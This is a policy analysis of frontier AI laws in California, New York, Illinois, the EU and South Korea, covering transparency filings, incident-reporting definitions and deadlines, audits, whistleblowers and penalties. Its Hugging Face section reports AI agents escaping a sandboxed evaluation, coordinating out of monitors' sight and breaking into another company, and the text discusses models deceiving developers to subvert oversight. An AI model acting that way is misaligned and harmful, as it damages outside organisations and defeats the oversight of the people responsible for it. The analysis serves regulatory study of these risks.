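| California: safety framework | Public | Once covered; material changes within 30 days | Trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or breach another law |
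| California: transparency report | Public | At or before release | The same |
| California: summaries of internal-use assessments | Office of Emergency Services | Normally every three months | The developer sends only a summary |
| EU Code: safety framework | AI Office; a summary for the public where necessary | Within five business days of approval | Nothing from the AI Office; sensitive details from the public |
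| EU Code: Model Report | AI Office; a summary for the public where necessary | By release | From the AI Office, only what national security law requires; sensitive details from the public |
| South Korea: results under Article 32 | Minister of Science and ICT | Within three months of confirmation, under the 2025 draft | Unclear |

California requires every frontier developer to publish a model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with the company's website and a way to contact it. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took under its framework. Developers can include all this in a system card, the technical document that leading companies already publish with new models, so the extra writing may be modest.

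If the laboratory removes something from a published document, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. It must also keep the full version for five years. AGORA's copy of the statute includes a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

The EU's Model Report must be much more detailed. In it, the company must justify its decision to proceed and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must include all test results that matter for understanding the risks, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the model's answers for themselves. It must also outline how it expects to develop the model over the next six months. A company that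 the AI Office believes is acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay.

The public is entitled to much less. The Code requires a company to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and a company could argue that it isn't necessary for its model. EU officials should learn far more about the model than California's will, but the public may learn more from the document California requires.

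### What South Korean operators send to the minister

Article 32 does not require operators to publish the results they submit to the minister. According to Baker Botts, the September 2025 draft notice would have required operators to file within three months of confirmation, every year after that, and within one month of any material change or new risk. The later draft may contain different deadlines.

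The first deadline depends on what "confirmation" means. If the laboratory trains its model at a steady rate for five months, it will pass 10^26 FLOP around 1 April. If that counted as confirmation, the filing would be due around 1 July, two months before release. If confirmation came only on release day, the filing would be due on 1 December, three months after release.

The wording of the Act supports the later date, though not conclusively. As BSA quotes it, the state-of-the-art condition applies to AI "built and operated" with such technology, and a half-trained model is not yet in operation. But the duty to identify and reduce risks covers the AI's whole life, including its development. The laboratory should therefore keep records from the start of training, even if it cannot yet know when to file them.

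According to Bae, Kim & Lee, the draft guidelines on submissions covered how to document the results, what to consider when preparing the documents, what evidence to provide, and how to file. Neither they nor Baker Botts describe what evidence the ministry would accept as sufficient. It might want raw test results or accept a summary. Baker Botts expects operators to keep records and cooperate when the ministry verifies a filing, so submitting only a statement that the company did the work would be risky.

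A sensible filing would follow the duties in the Act. It would set out the risks the laboratory considered, how it assessed each one, the results, the safeguards, any remaining risk, and the system for detecting and handling incidents. Since the draft guidelines referred to EU and American standards, the laboratory could probably take much of this from its EU Model Report.

### Models that stay inside the company

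A model can cause harm before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an evaluation by their developer. A company may also use a new model to write code or do research for months before customers see it.

California's law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for development or evaluation. Purely internal use therefore doesn't require a transparency report. But a large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards before using a model extensively in-house.

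The developer sends its quarterly summaries of internal-use assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services. It can choose a different schedule if the schedule is reasonable and it tells the office in writing. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request.

These summaries may contain little, because California does not specify how often or how thoroughly a developer must assess internal use. A company that does few assessments has little to summarise. Before asking for more, an official would have to recognise from a short summary that something was missing.

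The EU Code's decision rule covers use as well as release, including the developer's own use. A signatory that finds an unacceptable risk must deal with it before using the model internally. But the Model Report is due only when the model goes on the market, so the AI Office may learn little about a model that never does. One of the AI Act's recitals also excludes a developer's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. In South Korea, "built and operated" could include operation within the company, but South Korea's Act is unclear on this.

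### Keeping the documents current

The laboratory will keep changing its model after 1 September. Under the Code, it must update the Model Report if something seriously undermines its case that the risk is acceptable, such as a new ability, a near miss or a better test. If a change it plans to make would do this, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the changed version. Even without such an event, it normally sends the AI Office an update at least every six months while the model is among the laboratory's most capable on the market. The first six-month update would be due by about 1 March 2028.

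California requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model. Each developer must explain in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so two companies could make the same change and only one would have to report it. South Korea's 2025 draft left a similar gap by requiring a filing after a material change. BSA complains that the 2026 draft still does not define substantial modification.

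### Does any law forbid the release of a dangerous model?

None of the laws in California, New York, Illinois or South Korea contains a general ban on releasing a dangerous model. The EU comes closest, but its explicit rule against proceeding is in a voluntary Code that lets each signatory set its own limit.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a weapon of mass destruction. A court would have judged the risk for itself, so a developer could not have avoided the ban by writing a permissive framework. The amended law drops the ban and requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

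Developers could reasonably object that they cannot predict what a court will call unreasonable, particularly when experts disagree about the size of a risk. But courts already apply a similar standard to carelessness in other industries, and the vagueness would have encouraged caution in doubtful cases. Without a ban, the outcome depends more on the company's own standards. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, writing that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

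A company can still create a ban for itself. If its framework rules out releasing a model above a certain tier, doing so would break the Californian law. A company whose framework has no such rule does not take on this duty.

The EU's Code is voluntary, but the EU has stronger powers under the AI Act, which requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks whether or not they have signed the Code. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but developers do not need its approval before a release. South Korea's ministry can order a company to correct a breach, but Bae, Kim & Lee put the maximum fine for ignoring such an order at 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

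Suppose the laboratory finds in late August that its model is well above its own cyberattack threshold, and that the customer checks will not be ready until October. As a signatory of the Code, it must delay the release or restrict the model. In California, New York and Illinois, it must wait only if its framework makes those checks a condition of release. In South Korea, it must reduce the risk, but its first filing may not be due until December.

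## What must a covered developer report after an incident, and how fast?

The EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report serious incidents, and South Korea's draft notice would do the same. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted such requirements by July 2025, and that nobody had yet comprehensively analysed which designs suit which circumstances. Legislators have since chosen very different designs. For example, the South Korean draft might require a company to report within a day an event that would not count as an incident in California.

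### What counts as an incident

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

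The first three kinds of incident require actual harm. A developer doesn't have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody is hurt. Nor does it have to report a model escaping its control without injuring anyone, unless the model also deceived the developer. A single injury, such as a broken wrist, is enough for the first and third kinds. Financial harm must exceed $1 billion in a single incident. If a model escaped its developer's control and took $900 million from bank accounts, California would still not require a report unless the case met the deception test.

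New York and Illinois define the term identically, according to the Institute for Law & AI commentary *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

The EU's AI Act also defines a serious incident by its consequences, but its list is longer. An incident or malfunction of an AI system counts if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025). Companies have complained that many of these terms are vague.

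The EU's list of harms includes neither loss of control nor deception. The Code of Practice partly makes up for this by setting a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and cases where a model copies its own weights to an outside system. But a voluntary code can't widen the Act's definition, so a developer that hasn't signed it could argue that a breach counts only if it also causes one of the listed harms.

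South Korea's draft has the broadest definition. According to BSA's description of the August 2026 version, an incident is a failure of the AI, or something similar, that causes a risk to materialise or seriously harms public safety. Because "risk" includes harm to fundamental rights and the draft sets no minimum severity, a system that leaked one person's medical record might qualify. A model that deceived its developer in a laboratory probably would not qualify if it affected no one outside.

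### The deadlines

The table gives the deadlines, the event that starts each clock and the authority that receives the report.

| Rules | Deadline | Clock starts when the developer | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: August 2026 draft | 24 hours for a first notice; then 7 days to report the initial response and 15 days to report the outcome, both counted from the first notice | Becomes aware of the incident | Ministry of Science and ICT |
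| EU: Code of Practice | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm | Becomes aware of its model's involvement | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Discovers the incident, or the imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police |
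| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is such a risk | Determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, from 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is such a risk | Identifies the incident | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority |

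The EU's day limits come from the Code. The Act itself only requires developers to report "without undue delay", according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Signatories must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The American states require notice within 24 hours only in emergencies, and developers must send it to whichever authority can respond. South Korea would apply that deadline to every incident. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three state laws and shows that their incident deadlines differ only for ordinary cases, where California allows five times as long as the other two states.

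The event that starts the clock can matter as much as the length of the deadline. California's statute doesn't specify whether a company "discovers" an incident when its engineers notice something wrong or when its lawyers conclude that the event fits the definition. Under the second reading, a slow legal review postpones the deadline. New York has largely closed this gap with a second trigger, quoted in the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, which applies once the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. In Illinois, the 72 hours run from when the company identifies the incident, according to the Daily Herald, a local newspaper. That could be as ambiguous as California's wording.

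A Californian report can be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to. South Korea's final report would have to give the cause, the extent of the damage, the steps taken to remove any remaining danger, and a plan to prevent a repetition. The EU Code similarly requires a root cause analysis that covers any safeguards that failed. To make companies less reluctant to report, the European Commission states in its reporting template that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

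### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off some of the safeguards in customers' versions and ran the models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents based on two models, one of them unreleased, got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for information about the test. No human had told them to. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

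Arnold and Llerena went through California's four categories within days of the announcement. Nobody was physically injured and the financial damage was limited, which ruled out the first three. The fourth has three parts, and they considered the last one the hardest to satisfy:

- **Deception of the developer.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But they may simply have used every means available to them, without hiding anything.
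- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.** The incident happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking ability on set tasks. It did not expect an attack on a real company.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** An attack with modest consequences is a long way from 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Facts that emerged in August make the first part easier to satisfy. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff described the models working together through message boards without human involvement, which looks more like evading monitoring than a single agent overreaching would. This coordination does less to satisfy the third part, and California took the narrow view.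 The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

If OpenAI trained the models with fewer than 10^26 operations, it would not have to report to California, however an incident is defined, because the state encourages but does not require reports about models below that threshold.

In the EU, by contrast, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the intrusion was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did inform the AI Office. One likely gap is an incident that involves only an unreleased model, since the Act's duties for general-purpose models mostly depend on the model being put on the market.

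OpenAI must have known about its agents' role by 21 July, so every deadline in the table runs from that date. An earlier start date would make every deadline earlier.

| Rules | In force in July 2026? | Reportable? | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's draft | No | Plausibly, if Article 32 covered the models | 22 July, with further reports by 29 July and 6 August |
| New York and Illinois | No | Probably not, because they share California's definition | 24 July, if it had qualified |
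| EU Code | Yes, though the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August | Yes, according to Herbosch and Bastians | 26 July, as a cybersecurity breach |
| California | Yes | No, according to the state | 5 August, if it had qualified |

The South Korean answer depends on whether officials would treat the theft of a company's data as an infringement of a fundamental right such as property or privacy. It also assumes that the models met all three conditions of Article 32, although the government believed in January that no model did.

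Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), and none of them triggered California's law either. The state's Attorney General has since sued OpenAI over the security practices behind the attack (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), so a company can face a lawsuit over an incident it had no duty to report.

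### Proposals to close the gap

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. The company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The word "could" is the important change because the rule would apply even if no injury had occurred. An expert quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez said tougher rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors, which may find compliance harder to afford.

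SB 53 already applies to incidents during internal use, and its reporting form includes a question about them, so extending the law to unreleased models would not be enough by itself. The July incident fell outside the law mainly because the definition requires injury, enormous damage or a kind of deception that is hard to prove. The law does have a gap for models early in training, because read literally it counts them as frontier models only once they pass 10^26 operations, but closing that gap would not have made this intrusion reportable.

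Scott Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, argues that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead. That bill treated a model's autonomous behaviour or a critical failure of the developer's controls as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The July intrusion would have been more likely to qualify, though lawyers could still have argued about the increase in risk.

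Arnold and Llerena would drop that test from basic reporting. They point out that a developer often can't tell whether an event shows a greater danger until someone has investigated it, and the incident report is supposed to start that investigation. They propose that developers report anything unexpected that reveals advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or a failure of safety and security. They would always count theft of a model or loss of control, whether or not it caused harm. They would let officials adjust the list, since some kinds of events will become familiar and no longer worth reporting.

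They also want reports to include more information. After OpenAI's first announcement, outsiders did not know how well it had secured the test environment, how long it took to notice the breach, whether there had been earlier warning signs, or how soon it contacted Hugging Face. California's form does not require any of these details, so even if OpenAI had been obliged to file a report, it could have complied in a few sentences.

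### Australia, where no duty applied

Australia had no frontier AI law when OpenAI told the government in September about an AI agent's intrusion into a government website, so OpenAI decided what to disclose and when. 김 reports that the government was dissatisfied, but the government could not point to a deadline OpenAI had missed or a question the company had to answer.

The Australian government says it needs its planned law to help it discover early when agents act outside their instructions, and respond quickly. To do that, it will have to avoid copying the American definition of an incident. A Californian rule would not have required OpenAI to report its agent's break-in to a website, because nobody was injured, unless the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Copying California's reporting form would not have done much to improve the quality of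 the disclosure either. South Korea's draft is closer to what the Australian government wants, because it requires later reports to cover the cause, the damage and the remedy.

### Objections to the South Korean draft

BSA accepts that developers should report grave incidents, but it thinks the South Korean draft would also make them report trivial ones. It is unclear, for example, whether harm to a person's body must be a physical injury, how bad an injury must be, and which infringements of rights are serious enough. A company might therefore report inaccurate answers from a chatbot just to be safe. Its staff would have less time for real incidents, and officials would have to find the real threats among many minor reports. BSA would limit the duty to specific harms such as death, serious injury and substantial property damage.

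Over-reporting is a reasonable worry, even with few covered companies, because one popular model can make many small mistakes. But BSA's remedy would leave South Korea with much the same gap as California. BSA filed its comment three days after OpenAI, one of its members, asked California to address conduct even if it injures no one. Requiring reports of listed events, such as an agent's unauthorised access to another organisation's systems or the theft of weights, would exclude wrong answers but still cover incidents that injure no one.

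BSA's second objection concerns when the 24 hours start. They could start when a company first suspects an incident, reasonably believes one has occurred, or confirms one. BSA prefers confirmation, which would spare companies from reporting false alarms. But a company controls its own investigation and could delay the report by taking longer to confirm. New York's reasonable-belief test is a better compromise. BSA has a stronger case when it asks the ministry to specify who must report, since it would achieve little to punish a developer for not reporting a customer's accident that it could not have known about.

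BSA also considers the deadlines too short and asks the ministry to bring the first one closer to those in the EU and California. It mistakenly cites the AI Act's deadlines for high-risk systems, meaning AI used in sensitive fields, instead of those for frontier models. Its general point still holds, since even the Code's shortest deadline is two days.

The 24-hour notice is easier to defend than the 15-day report. For the notice, the company only has to tell the ministry that an incident has occurred. Within another 15 days, it must establish the cause, measure the damage, remove any remaining danger and plan how to prevent a repetition. This may be impossible for a complicated incident. METR called its independent investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion brief, yet published it on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI's announcement. BSA suggests that companies submit the final report as soon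 as practicable, but a fixed deadline with the option of an interim report would put more pressure on a company that is reluctant to finish its report.

Early notice is most useful while an attack is still going on, or when other organisations have the same weakness and officials can warn them. California's legislature justified its own rule similarly, finding that authorities need prompt information about "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". But Arnold and Llerena would require rapid reports only for a small group of the most severe incidents, and they accept a slower schedule for many others, possibly including ones like the July intrusion. Where an urgent report would interfere with the response, they suggest a simple notice first and the details later. South Korea's three stages already follow that pattern, so the ministry could meet much of BSA's objection by extending the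 last stage and leaving the first unchanged.

BSA's remaining request is for the notice to confirm that companies can use their existing security incident procedures to deal with remaining risks and prevent a recurrence. Many AI incidents are also security incidents, and companies often base these procedures on the US government's NIST Cybersecurity Framework or the international standard ISO/IEC 27035. The ministry could easily grant this request, and it can still take up any of these points in the final notice.

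### What California has received so far

California has required incident reports since January 2026, but it appears to have published no figures on those it has received. The Office of Emergency Services' *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes an online portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. The office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. It can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities and other state agencies, but the public can't obtain them through a records request.

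The first public information should come from an annual report to the legislature and the governor. California's register of agency reports gives the due date as 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The statutory text published by Counsel Stack requires the office to anonymise and aggregate the information, and to omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because so few developers are covered, readers could easily guess which company a detailed description referred to, so the office may publish little more than a count.

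A low count could mean that serious incidents are rare, that developers fail to report them, or that the definition excludes most of what goes wrong, as it excluded the escapes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in July. Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and they consider how to sort that information one of the main choices the state still has to make. New York may reveal somewhat more once its law takes effect. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists wider access to incident reports and a yearly AI safety report from the new office among the law's advantages over California's.

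## Who checks compliance, and what have the checks found?

Frontier AI laws rely on documents that developers write about themselves, so the laws' effectiveness depends heavily on who can check those documents. The EU's supervisor can test a model directly, while the American states mostly collect filings and can sue over bad or missing ones. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have fined a company under any of these laws. The most revealing evidence about a developer's conduct has come from a California investigation that led to a lawsuit under older laws.

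### The supervisors and their powers

In South Korea, the Ministry of Science and ICT enforces Article 32. If it suspects a breach or receives a complaint, it can demand documents and send officials to inspect a company's premises and records. It can then order the company to stop or correct the breach. A company that breaches Article 32 risks a fine only if it ignores such an order.

The ministry is mostly not inspecting yet either, because the grace period defers investigations as well as fines. The grace period could end as early as January 2027. Most developers that might come under Article 32 are foreign, and a foreign company with no office in South Korea must appoint a representative there if it is large enough. According to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, one of the tests of size is total revenue of 1 trillion won, about $662 million. The ministry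 can send orders to the representative.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. It may appoint independent experts for this and ask for access to the model or its source code. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers, including for refusing access or supplying misleading information. A contested case would probably take longer than the four months since then.

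California's SB 53 divides the work among three bodies. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, and the Attorney General can sue. None of them approves a safety framework before a company publishes it, and the law gives none of them an express right to test a model.

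New York has created a specialised supervisor, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within its Department of Financial Services. DIGIT will receive incident reports and runs the register that opened in November 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT can also impose penalties for some failures to file information or pay the state's fee. The Attorney General brings the larger cases and on 17 November announced a new unit to handle them.

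DIGIT does not certify that a registered company's models are safe, so registration is not a licence. *"중대 사고 시 72시간 내 보고"…美 뉴욕, 첨단 AI 기업 감독 본격화* (김, 2026) reports that the state may take action against companies that fail to register, but has not said what action. It also describes a new research centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and review companies' frameworks with DIGIT. The centre could give New York some of the technical capacity that California lacks, though developers might still refuse it access to unreleased models.

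Both New York enforcers are new. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that DIGIT got its first full-time employee in September 2026, and the Attorney General's unit was still hiring in November. Bot Mutiny notes that incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot make up for any shortage of staff by reading them.

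In Illinois, companies file their disclosure statements with the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. From 2027 a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the agency will learn little from it about the model itself.

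The attorney general enforces the law in all three states, but the New York and Illinois agencies can also impose smaller penalties over filings and fees. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, a newsletter on state legislation, slightly oversimplifies by describing enforcement as exclusive to the attorney general. Private citizens cannot sue under any of the three laws, so a competitor or an injured customer cannot bring a case if the attorney general lacks the staff or the will to do so.

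### What the Illinois audit examines

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result.

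These conditions exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which is itself a conflict. If only about ten companies need an audit, an auditor that loses one of them as a client could lose a tenth of its market. Financial auditors have a similar problem, but they usually have many more clients.

The audit mainly covers compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes it as a check on whether the developer meets its legal obligations and an assessment of the developer's internal controls. The auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The statute does not require the auditor to decide whether the model is safe enough.

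The invented laboratory's framework requires extra safeguards once a model solves 50% of a set of hacking challenges, and its model solved 44%. An auditor could check that the laboratory ran the test, recorded the score correctly and drew out the model's full ability, as it had promised in its framework. If so, the auditor could find substantial compliance even if the 50% threshold was reckless. The audit would be more useful if the model had scored 52% and the laboratory had released it without the safeguards.

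Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. It must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards. Officials therefore know that a full report exists and who signed it, but they start with the same redacted text as the public and would have to obtain the rest through an investigation.

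Illinois's delay of audits until 2028 probably has more to do with a shortage of qualified auditors than with a lack of frameworks to check. MultiState suggests that the delay gives the field time to build up auditing expertise. According to both law firms, the duty to have a framework begins in Illinois on the same day as the audit requirement, so auditors will have no Illinois framework to check before then. But large developers have needed a framework in California since January 2026, and Illinois could have had auditors start with those. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies hold a trial audit before the first compulsory one, which would also give the auditors practice.

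New York may go further. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second version of the state's law that would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors. Licensing would let the state exclude auditors who are too lenient, whereas Illinois lets the company being audited choose its auditor.

### Employees as a source of evidence

An auditor visits once a year and mostly sees what is in the company's records. An employee may know that a team skipped a test or that a manager overruled a warning. California and Illinois protect some of these employees from retaliation.

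The Illinois law protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for disclosing a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such disclosures. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on it, and inform officers and directors of reports every quarter, excluding any officer or director whom a report accuses.

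California's definition of a covered employee is practically the same. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), a local news investigation, criticizes late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards. The definition clearly covers a safety researcher, but it may not cover an engineer who maintains the company's computers and notices an agent where it should not be, because safety incidents are not part of that engineer's job. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left traces in ordinary computer systems, so people outside the safety team may well be the first to see such evidence.

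California's general labour law narrows the gap because it already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the authorities. That includes reports that a large developer has departed from its own framework, which is illegal under SB 53. The gap remains for the engineer when a practice is dangerous but the framework allows it. New York's frontier law seems to have no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on general labour law. In the EU, general whistleblower protections have covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026.

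### How large the penalties are

The table sets the maximum penalties against the invented laboratory's $8 billion in yearly revenue.

| Rules | Maximum penalty | Time the laboratory takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring an order | 80 seconds |
| California | $1 million per violation | About 1 hour |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | About 1 hour, then just over 3 hours |
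| EU | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |

The South Korean fine is too small to deter a large company by itself. If the ministry ordered a company to suspend a service, the lost sales could far exceed the fine for ignoring the order. A foreign company would have reason to comply only if it cared about its reputation or its future dealings with the government.

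The American totals depend on how courts count violations, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes as legally unclear under California's law. Suppose a laboratory promised to test a model ten times during training and did not test it at all. A court could count this as one violation or ten. In Illinois, the maximum penalty would be $1 million for one violation and $28 million for ten, if each missed test after the first counted as a subsequent violation. Even the larger sum is 0.35% of the laboratory's revenue.

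The vetoed SB 1047 would have tied the penalty to the cost of the model's compute. Using Heim and Koessler's estimate of chip rental prices, the laboratory's training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $350 million, and the penalty for a first violation could have been $35 million.

The amounts matter more to a smaller company. A $1 million penalty would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that has just passed the $500 million threshold. Below that threshold, the main American penalties may not apply. EconoTimes and Levi and colleagues say the New York and Illinois penalties, like California's, apply to large frontier developers. The invented start-up must report incidents in all three states, but it is unclear what any of those states could do if it didn't.

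Penalties for missing paperwork are even lower. In Illinois, operating without a disclosure statement can cost a company $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid fees. A company might still want to avoid a public finding that it broke a safety law, since customers and other regulators could use the finding against it. In the EU, an order to withdraw a model could also cost far more than the fine.

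### How much the frameworks promise

An enforcer can show that a company broke its own framework only if the framework makes specific commitments. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, looked for such commitments in the frameworks of 12 developers. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score, they recorded supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

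Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 51%.

| Area | Median score | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Governance has the widest gap, and it is probably the easiest to close because a company can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without new science. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented a position similar to a dedicated executive risk officer. Companies can't fix their risk analysis by copying one another, because their combined best practices reach only 28% in that area.

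These percentages reflect what each company's framework contains, not how safe the company is, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The benchmark is also demanding, because aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices. Another team might have weighted the criteria differently.

The study gives better evidence about accountability. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measure risk relative to their competitors, so if one company lowers its standards, the others can follow without breaking any promise. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to the companies themselves than to outsiders trying to hold them to account. An Illinois auditor will have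 the same difficulty checking a promise to act "as appropriate".

The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. California's law now partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish material changes and their reasons for them. The study graded frameworks from 2025, before the law took effect, so individual grades may well have changed.

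Whether a company has complied can depend on the wording of its own safety framework. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high under its framework. The group argued that this rating required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI said the requirement applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it had complied with the law. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. No lawsuit over the release appears to have followed.

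### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion and the company's testing practices. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules, but not SB 53.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community shares, such as a factory's pollution of a town's air. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public about how carefully it tested its models, and that the tests endangered anyone with a computer connected to the internet. To win on these grounds, the state does not have to show that a model used 10^26 operations, that anyone was injured or that the intrusion was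 a critical safety incident. The state could still use SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice.

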